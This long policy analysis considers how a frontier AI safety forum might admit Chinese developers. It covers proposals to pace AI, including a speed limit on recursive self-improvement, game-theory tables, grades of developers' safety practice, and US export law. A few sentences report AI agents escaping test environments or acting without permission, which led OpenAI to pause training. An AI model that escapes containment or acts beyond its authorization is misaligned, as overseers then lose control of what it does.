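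Amodei described four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wanted the United States to withhold advanced chips and stop unauthorised distillation, and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reported that, in an interview the next day, he called the possibility that China would not slow down the "hardest dilemma" in his proposal.

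In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He still wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

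Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, but did not name China.

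They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Anyone can calculate the score for an open-weight model, so outsiders could measure many Chinese models without their developers' help, though only after release. For a closed model, outsiders would need the developer's cooperation. Scores are comparable only if developers use the same test text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

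Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman proposed limits without saying where the first one should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They argued that rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind. That argument applies to Chinese competitors as much as to American ones, so Altman and Brockman's silence on China is a large gap.

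### Chinese replies

Senior Chinese AI experts responded within days to the American calls to slow down, at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Their positions vary, although the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that relayed a South China Morning Post report in early December, described the experts as rejecting the calls.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress because of any single worry. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such a rule would be a capability threshold, somewhat like OpenAI's proposal, in which the first limit depends on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

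Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace of development. He wanted evidence and market forces to set it, and cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with continuing innovation. He also called for mandatory incident reporting. His suspicion of motives is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain from rules that held back their competitors. Chinese companies trying to catch up would also gain if American companies alone slowed down.

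Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, said that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. If he is right, an agreement to stop at a limit would need a safety margin below it, or tests during training, because a developer that tests only the finished model may already have crossed the limit.

State media were more hostile. After Amodei's September essay, the newspaper Global Times accused him of following a "Cold War playbook". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper's claim that the aim was "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge about technological barriers has some basis, because Amodei openly wanted to restrict China's access to chips and extend the American lead. But he also proposed limits on American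 companies, including his own, which would be unnecessary if his only goal were to hold China back.

Amodei's wording may have made agreement harder. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci objected that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. He acknowledged that the study covered the public and not political leaders, so it is only indirect evidence of how China's leaders would respond.

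No Chinese developer appears to have publicly accepted or rejected any of these proposals. That fits their leaders' earlier silence on AI risk, which Reuters noted in The Straits Times. Gao, Gong, Xue and Global Times do not speak for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, so a forum would have to ask these companies directly whether they would accept a limit.

### How long the American lead would last

American developers could slow down alone for a while without falling behind. Epoch AI's estimates, given earlier, put the lag of the best open-weight models at four months, or six by a stricter test, and that of Chinese models in general at seven. If other developers keep up their pace, the remaining lead is:

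Lead left = current lag − length of the leaders' delay

Anthropic's six-week delay (about 1.4 months) is roughly a third of a four-month lead and a fifth of a seven-month one. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The table shows how much of the lead would remain after delays of different lengths if every American developer took part and no Chinese developer did. A negative number means Chinese developers would be ahead.

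| Delay by all American developers | Lead left from 4 months | Lead left from 6 months | Lead left from 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.6 months | 4.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Half speed for one year (6 months lost) | −2 months | 0 | 1 month |
| One year | −8 months | −6 months | −5 months |
| Two years | −20 months | −18 months | −17 months |

The existing lead is therefore enough for a delay of weeks or a few months, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants. To make up the difference, the United States would have to slow Chinese developers by other means or persuade them to slow down too.

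These figures are rough. The four-month lag compares open-weight models with closed ones, and not every leading Chinese model is open. Anthropic's six-week delay also does not reduce the national lead of the United States if OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model on schedule.

Postponing training is also different from postponing a release. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while the start of its next training run slipped to January. That delay will affect the ranking of released models only from when the next model would otherwise have come out.

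Chinese developers might also slow down when the leaders do, because they learn from published American methods and, if the distillation allegations are true, from the outputs of American models. If a one-year American delay slowed them by six months, the American lead would shrink by six months instead of 12. American developers with a four-month lead would avoid being overtaken only if the delay slowed their Chinese competitors by at least eight months, and would keep their whole lead only if it slowed them by all 12.

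A shortage of chips makes the negative numbers in the table less likely. Chinese developers have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. They would probably find it much easier to catch up with a paused American frontier than to get eight months ahead of it, which would take more experiments and larger training runs.

Waiting periods would delay developers by less than their full length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Even if a waiting period removed all of that help, progress would fall only to about half speed, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a developer by 30 to 45 days. A company that trained four frontier models a year would lose at most four to six months. The true loss would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model. But six months is also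 the estimated lag between Chinese and American developers, so a law that applied only to American developers could still use up most of their lead within a year.

A fixed capability limit works differently from a delay. Suppose all American developers stop at a level they reach in January, and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind. That developer would reach the limit in August. The limit would hold until then even without its agreement, but would hold afterward only if it stopped too. The forum could therefore start without Chinese members, but it would have about seven months to bring them in.

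### Why each side might keep going

A simple game shows why developers might reject a limit that would benefit all of them. It treats the American developers as one player and the Chinese developers as the other, and each player either limits development or continues. The scores are illustrative:

- If only one side continues, it gains 4 points from its advantage and the other side loses 4.
- Dangerous models harm everyone. Both sides lose 2 points if one continues and 3 if both do. The second player adds less danger because the two risks overlap.

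In each cell, the American score comes first.

| | Chinese developers limit | Chinese developers continue |
|---|---|---|
| **American developers limit** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **American developers continue** | 2, −6 | −3, −3 |

If the Chinese developers limit development, the Americans do better by continuing (2 instead of 0). If the Chinese developers continue, the Americans again do better by continuing (−3 instead of −6). The same is true for the Chinese developers. Both therefore continue and lose 3 points each, although each would have scored 0 if both had limited development.

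The result changes if both sides believe the danger is greater. In the next table, each side loses 5 points if only one continues and 8 if both do.

| | Chinese developers limit | Chinese developers continue |
|---|---|---|
| **American developers limit** | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| **American developers continue** | −1, −9 | −8, −8 |

Each side now prefers to limit development if it expects the other to do so, and to continue if it expects the other to continue. Neither gains from breaking a working agreement, so the main problem is whether each trusts the other to limit.

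Limits can hold only if both sides are convinced of the danger. If the Americans use the scores in the second table and the Chinese developers use those in the first, the Chinese developers will continue development whatever the Americans do. The Americans will expect this and continue too.

Whether the agreement holds also depends on how much an exclusive advantage is worth. If it is worth 6 points instead of 4 in the second table, a side that continues alone scores 1, and there is again an incentive to break the agreement. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the advantage is worth a great deal.

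Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, have built a more detailed two-player model. It includes the gap between the players and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. According to a columnist in The New Indian Express, that outcome ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. The columnist observed that Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

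A forum has a reason to include Chinese developers before they agree to any limit, because detailed evidence about how American models have escaped control could change their view of the danger. They are more likely to take that evidence seriously from engineers who can answer questions than from an essay that also calls for tighter chip controls. But the evidence might not persuade them, or they might conclude that the problem is American companies' carelessness.

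Both tables leave out competition within each country. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and DeepSeek with Moonshot, so neither "player" can simply decide to stop. The tables also exaggerate the temptation to rush during short delays, since a developer seven months behind cannot take the lead during a six-week American pause.

### Commitments that depend on others joining

A conditional commitment binds a developer only if certain others accept the same limit. No signatory has to stop alone, which removes the worst outcome in each table (−6 or −9). The two sides then either limit development together or both continue, and each prefers the first. This works only if each side would quickly discover cheating by the other.

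Making a limit depend on every company joining gives each one a veto. Tech Trenches describes a June pledge by Anthropic that applied only if every rival slowed down too, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same problem. It opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

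A forum could set a lower bar, such as having a limit take effect once every developer within eight months of the leader had signed. Developers further behind could join as they caught up. On Epoch's estimates, the required signatories would probably include at least one Chinese company, but a company years away from the threshold would not have a veto.

American developers would also have to say what they would do if China joined. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Such a pause would largely remove Amodei's concern about authoritarian states, but he also opposes a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes developers can build it safely. Until he answers, a Chinese developer cannot tell whether agreeing to a pause would change anything.

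Chinese developers also need a way to accept the limits. If the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed on them privately, Moonshot would have nothing to sign. A public text open to any developer, like the Seoul commitments, would let Chinese developers sign without gaining access to confidential discussions.

### Who should move first

American developers could limit development first, and to some extent they already are. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment. American companies can take short pauses like these without waiting for Beijing, and can learn which limits are practical. They remain ahead as long as the delays are shorter than their lead.

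But unilateral steps are a weak signal if nobody can see them. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date or will see training begin. In its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month, so the delay is probably real. A Chinese competitor would still find it hard to judge how much Anthropic had given up. The signal would be stronger if Anthropic published its start dates and the evaluators who already work inside the company confirmed them.

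If the United States and China start limiting development together, neither has to trust the other to follow later. But it is hard to choose a rule that both consider fair, because China stays behind if everyone slows by the same amount. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to reach a mutual deal. Threats might get Beijing to negotiate, but they would also support its claim that limits on development are a way to contain China.

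A common capability limit would be easier for China to accept, because Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached it. The United States would then have to give up most of its lead in released models. That conflicts with Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead and with Trump's promise to stay ahead. To make a joint deal, Washington would therefore have to decide whether it values the limit more than its lead.

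Governments can impose limits on companies that would never accept them voluntarily, and Beijing has the authority to make every Chinese developer comply. China confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, which could include such limits. The US and China could negotiate through their AI dialogue and its incident channel, although The Free Press Journal described the current status of both as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart in the talks, He Lifeng, apparently did not discuss the matter further when leaders gathered in Shenzhen in November.

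The main obstacle is that neither government supports a general slowdown. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal the day after it appeared, and China officially emphasizes development. According to NDTV, Washington also hesitates to press Beijing because China controls supplies of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Companies could wait years for an agreement between the governments.

Governments could start with narrower limits. In 1963, the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express uses this example to question Amodei's comparison of a speed limit on self-improvement with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Cold War negotiations that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training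 its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the lowest of Amodei's four levels, would not require measuring the speed of research, though compliance would still be difficult to check.

It would be most practical for American developers to start with short, visible limits and publish the conditions for extending them. They should invite Chinese developers to sign the longer commitment at the start, even if it does not yet bind anyone. Governments would have to take over before the American lead ran out, which current estimates suggest would take four to seven months if American development stopped completely, or eight to 14 months if it continued at half speed.

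## Choosing which Chinese developers to admit, and in what role

A forum that wants to include Chinese developers has to decide which ones to admit and in what role. It can handle this like any other admission, by publishing its criteria, collecting evidence on each applicant, asking for whatever is missing, and choosing the role based on the evidence. In 2026, four of China's strongest developers probably all pass a reasonable test of capability, but on the public evidence, none of them fully passes the Frontier Model Forum's test of safety practice.

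### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's criteria are a good starting point because they already apply to six American companies. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum asked three things of a member:

- **Capability.** The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must review models' safety throughout their life, in a way that can delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations.
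- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, as it stood in September 2026, also sets a capability threshold. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if it outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum chose a wider definition than "state of the art" to bring in more companies that could contribute.

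In practice, a developer meets the capability criterion if it is less than about a year behind the leader. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a year's progress is worth about 14 points, that meant scoring above about 145 at the end of May 2026. The best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu scored roughly 150. DeepSeek probably passes too, since its V4.1 Flash tied with Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Admission therefore depends mostly on the safety criteria.

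### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort. The signatories included six of the eight developers introduced at the start: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). Moonshot and Xiaomi were not on the first list. The English copy in the AGORA policy database, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), is easy to misread because it lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu.

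The commitments closely resemble those companies signed in Seoul seven months earlier. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese version directly.

| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
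| Responsibility | A named leader and a specialised safety team | Internal accountability, with assigned roles |
| Risk limits | "Realistic" risk baselines that each company sets | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable |
| If the risk is too high | A process for identifying and reducing risks | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
| Testing | Red-teaming (simulated attacks) before each release or update | Red-teaming for severe threats, and attention to outside evaluations |
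| Data and infrastructure | Protection against poisoned training data, encryption, regular penetration tests | Mainly security for unreleased model weights |
| Open-weight release | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate clause |
| Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures and of models' abilities, limits and risks | A published risk framework, with more detail for governments |
| Research | Risks from agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements" | Risks from frontier models |

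The second and third rows matter most for admission. A company can keep every Chinese commitment without deciding what would make it stop a release, so signing them does not show that it meets the Forum's requirement for a review that can delay deployment. Singer suggests that Beijing may see such red lines as too restrictive while it is counting on AI for economic growth. The Chinese text is stronger on data security and open-weight models, and Seoul's signatories could usefully borrow those provisions.

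The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but government backing gives them more weight. According to Singer, a pledge the same alliance organised in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

A revised version, CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It adds a promise to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk fields, and another to join international dialogues and share experience in identifying and reducing risks. A Chinese company that wants to join a mixed forum can cite the second promise at home. But the revision drops the earlier phrase about "uncontrollable elements", so it is weaker on systems that escape human control.

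There is little evidence that companies keep these promises. In a comment under AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a reader claims that DeepSeek and others disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the first version, and links to a CAICT website. This isn't proof, but a forum can easily ask each applicant for its disclosure.

### Risk frameworks and model reports

A published risk framework is better evidence than a signature because it lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no such framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

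Zhipu's missing framework is the most serious of the three, because the company promised one at Seoul in May 2024. The French developer Mistral made the same promise and had not published a framework either. Chinese law does not make up for the lack of a framework. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped shape Chinese AI policy, said in an interview that China's frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, summarised her view in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), saying that the regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

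China has a domestic model for such a framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. It does not bind DeepSeek or any other company, but a forum could accept it as a template, which would answer the complaint that Chinese applicants must copy an American document.

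Developers' own model reports contain some safety evidence, though much of it is old. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 included safety tests and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described simulated attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so applicants should supply equivalent results for their current models. These tests also mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how much damage it could do if it complied.

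### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest independent comparison of Chinese and American developers. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the areas. The table shows overall scores for six of the companies, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

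| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |

These grades measure disclosure as much as safety. The institute relied mainly on public documents and acknowledged that it often could not distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, or check companies' claims. It also sent a survey, which Zhipu answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

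Some indicators favour Western companies. The information-sharing area, for example, counts reports to the G7 and signatures on the EU's code of practice. To reduce this bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. It also concluded that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected that regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. Chinese regulation may therefore raise these companies' scores while the indicators that favour Western companies lower them.

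The gap between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful, and the index does not grade Moonshot. The institute chose the companies to grade in April, partly from a public leaderboard. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time. DeepSeek released V4 after that selection.

CAICT runs its own tests, and the industry alliance helps recruit companies. In July 2025, it published results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI notes that most of the results are anonymous, which makes them nearly useless for judging one applicant. CAICT planned another round for June and July 2026, with certificates and public results, so any applicant that took part should have results to show.

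CAICT also tests for things a frontier safety forum may not care about. Working with Ant Group, it examined DeepSeek's R1 and reported that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of "content security" risk. A forum should therefore ask for the test questions as well as the score.

### Four developers against the criteria

Zhipu has given the most public evidence that it is willing to contribute. It answered the survey and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), helped found a working group on security and data sharing between AI agents with Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei in December 2024. Singer reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit and that a lack of interest may not explain why most did not sign the commitments.

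| Criterion | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Moonshot | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Probably met: Artificial Analysis tied V4.1 Flash with GLM-5.3 | Met: Epoch AI gave GLM-5.1 149.9 | Met: Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 151.6 | Met: Epoch AI gave Qwen 3.6 Max Preview 150.2 |
| Public risk guidelines | Partly met: on AGORA's list of signatories, but Future of Life Institute found no framework | Partly met: signed both sets of commitments, but Future of Life Institute found no framework | **Gap:** not on AGORA's list or the February 2025 Seoul list | Partly met: on AGORA's list, but Future of Life Institute found no framework |
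| Review that can stop a release | **Gap:** Future of Life Institute gave its risk assessment an F | **Gap:** Future of Life Institute noted some incident response, but gave an F | **Gap:** the Kimi K2 report covers tests, not release decisions | **Gap:** Future of Life Institute noted two safety teams, but gave an F |
| Outside testing | Partly met: ChinAI reports CAICT tests of two models | Partly met: ChinAI reports CAICT tests of four models | **Gap:** not among the three companies in ChinAI's account | Partly met: ChinAI reports CAICT tests of nine models |
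| Willingness to contribute | **Gap:** did not answer the Future of Life Institute survey | Some evidence: answered the survey and joined the agent group | **Gap:** only a reported invitation to the UN | Some evidence: contributed to the World Internet Conference report |

A gap in the table means a lack of public evidence, and the company may have private documents that fill it. Before rejecting an applicant, a forum should send it a list of the gaps and a deadline. The most useful document to request is a framework that states who can stop a release and on what grounds. Any of the four developers could write one in a few months, and a refusal would be informative.

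Zhipu comes closest to meeting the criteria, although its place on the US Entity List may limit what American members can share with it. Alibaba is close behind. According to the index, it disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against instructions, and it responded properly after an agent acted without permission.

### The same criteria applied to OpenAI and Meta

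OpenAI meets the Forum's criteria on paper, but its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the index reports that the company used a model widely in-house before finishing outside testing of it. Still, safety concerns led OpenAI to pause training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026.

Meta's case is less clear. Unlike the three graded Chinese developers, it has published a framework. But reviewers found that the framework did not disclose its thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had already found it unclear how much of the framework Meta had put into practice. Meta received a D- on current harms, while Zhipu and Alibaba each received a C-. If the Forum asked a Chinese applicant to prove that a safety review could halt a release,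 it would have to ask Meta for the same proof.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors. It does not grade Amazon or Microsoft, the other two companies on the Forum's June 2025 list.

The criteria are even-handed, and the lack of published frameworks is a legitimate reason to withhold full membership from Chinese applicants. But the process would be unfair if newcomers faced strict examination while sitting members faced none. Member companies' representatives also make up the Forum's board, so an applicant's competitors could be judging its safety record. A forum can address both problems by having an outside reviewer assess every member against the same list each year. It should also be prepared for awkward comparisons between developers. If it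 would admit xAI on its safety record, for instance, it would find it hard to justify refusing Zhipu, which scored higher.

### CnAISDA's origin and limits

Some forums may prefer to deal with an institution instead of choosing among companies. The obvious candidate is CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of it.

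The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced theirs. Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 were enthusiastic about creating one, and a month later the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. Because CnAISDA was eventually structured as a network, the government did not have to choose just one of them.

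DigiChina lists eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University, which is the main contact, and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both linked to the industry ministry.

None of the eight developers listed earlier is a member. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not a member either, although Zeng is closely involved in Chinese safety diplomacy.

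CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. As of June 2025, it imposed no binding requirements on developers, and Singer and colleagues found little sign that it would test models as the British and American institutes do. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its influence comes from people such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advise senior officials. A forum that gave CnAISDA a seat would gain a channel to the Chinese government, but it should not expect to learn the recent test results of developers such as DeepSeek.

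### Companies, institutions and individuals as representatives

Each possible representative has different information and authority.

| Representative | What it knows | What it can promise | Whose approval it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Its own test results, incidents and release plans | Its own conduct, within Chinese law | Its management's, and at least Beijing's tacit consent |
| CnAISDA | Chinese policy debates and its members' research | To take part in talks and carry messages, but not to bind a company or the state | Its member institutions' and, in practice, the government's |
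| A state-backed laboratory, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | Testing methods, its own models, and released models it has tested | Joint research and tests, but not other developers' conduct | Its leadership's and its state sponsors' |
| An academic attending personally | Research and, sometimes, official thinking | Only their own work and opinions | Often their university's; university presidents are generally party officials |

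The third column rules out some choices. A forum that wants members to report incidents needs developers, because nobody else in the table can commit to that. If it wants to compare ways of testing for dangerous biological knowledge, a laboratory may be the better partner, since it has less commercial interest in the result and can share methods without exposing an unreleased model. Academics are the easiest to invite and can speak most freely about disagreements inside China, but they may know no more about Moonshot's next model than foreign academics do.

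A forum can also combine them. For example, a developer could bring a researcher from a laboratory that has tested its models, so that other members could question someone who does not work for the company. Those members should first ask whether the company pays for the tests. The index found that developer funding also limits the independence of some outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

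### Four types of seat

Full membership suits a developer that meets every criterion and will accept the same duties as other members. Members of the Frontier Model Forum must pay fees for at least three years and help oversee the organisation. They also have an agreement, signed in March 2025, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. On present evidence, none of the four Chinese developers is ready for full membership.

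An observer attends general sessions and receives non-confidential papers, but has no vote. This role suits an applicant that is still writing its risk framework, or an institution such as CnAISDA that cannot take on a developer's duties. Observer status could become a way to exclude applicants permanently without openly rejecting them. The offer should therefore list the missing documents and set a date, perhaps a year away, when the forum must either promote the observer or explain why not.

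Membership of one working group gives a developer full rights on a single subject. This is the best first offer for Zhipu and Alibaba, which already have some record of cooperation. Zhipu could join a group on security between AI agents, or one on helping defenders use models during an attack, since Hugging Face relied on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 when it was attacked. Alibaba could join one on agents that act without permission. A narrow subject also makes it easier to keep both companies away from the American members' work on distillation.

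An invited expert contributes to a particular meeting or report and has no continuing duties. Academics and laboratory researchers fit this role well. The role also lets a forum meet engineers from a company it knows little about before either side commits to anything.

Moonshot is the hardest case because it had the highest-scoring Chinese model on both Epoch AI's May table and Artificial Analysis's October index, but has the least public evidence of safety practice among the four. Strict criteria would rank it last, even though a forum worried about the next powerful open-weight release has the most to learn from it. The forum should approach Moonshot first, invite its engineers to a technical meeting, and offer observer status if the company agrees to publish a framework by a fixed date. It should not waive the safety criteria for full membership, because that would show other applicants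 that a strong enough model excuses a weak safety record.

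## Laws that restrict a forum with Chinese members

Neither American nor Chinese law appears to forbid Chinese developers from joining a safety forum, but both restrict what members may tell one another. The American restrictions differ by company. Zhipu, which comes closest to meeting the safety criteria, faces much tighter American restrictions than Moonshot.

An organiser should check US export rules first, because a member can break them in a single conversation. The organiser should then check competition law, Chinese law and travel rules.

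### When a conversation counts as an export

US export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce, use or repair an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs the chip controls, sets out the scope of the rules in *Part 734*. In the version of 7 April 2026, they cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin abroad, with some exemptions. They don't cover information that is not technology, so a company can tell anyone how many people work on its safety team. But an unpublished method for making a model better at finding software flaws is probably technology.

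Under the same text, a company releases technology when a foreign person learns it by inspecting something, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. BIS treats a release inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where the foreign person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a Google engineer in California shows a slide to a visiting engineer from Moonshot, that can be an export to China. Showing the slide to a Chinese citizen who works for an American member on a temporary visa can be one too, though the organiser may not think of that person as a Chinese participant. American citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons.

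BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and anything else under the Export Administration Regulations is classed as EAR99. Companies can usually send EAR99 technology to China without a licence. Most unpublished knowledge about training and testing language models is probably EAR99, but the control list covers some dangerous subjects. Since March 2022 it has included technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to take data or run outside commands. It also includes technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, which matters to a forum that tests models' biological knowledge.

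### The exemption for published information

The rules stop applying to technology once the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website or presenting it at a conference open to anyone interested is enough. Researchers may also send an unpublished paper to co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference if they intend to make it public. The results of fundamental research are exempt too, provided the researchers are free to publish them.

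The intention to publish has to be real. If a company decides to keep a research result restricted or proprietary, the result comes under the export rules. A private exchange about weaknesses in unreleased models loses the exemption because its purpose is to keep the details from outsiders.

Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that BIS treats a standard circulated to all of an organization's members as published if any interested member of the public could join by paying the membership dues. The Frontier Model Forum could not rely on this, because it selects companies by capability and safety record. A forum open to anyone who paid could use the exemption for published material, but it would have little control over who saw its findings.

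### What Entity List status forbids

An American company may meet a company on the Entity List and sit on a committee with it, but it needs a licence to give that company controlled items. For many listed companies, those items include EAR99 technology. An American company could therefore share an unpublished test method with Moonshot without a licence, if Moonshot is not on the list, but would need one to share it with Zhipu.

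BIS added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. It said it would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's eight member institutions, so inviting CnAISDA instead of a developer does not avoid the problem. DeepSeek was not on the list when Collins reported in 2026 that the White House had held off adding it. Since BIS can add a company at any time, an organiser should check the list again shortly before each session.

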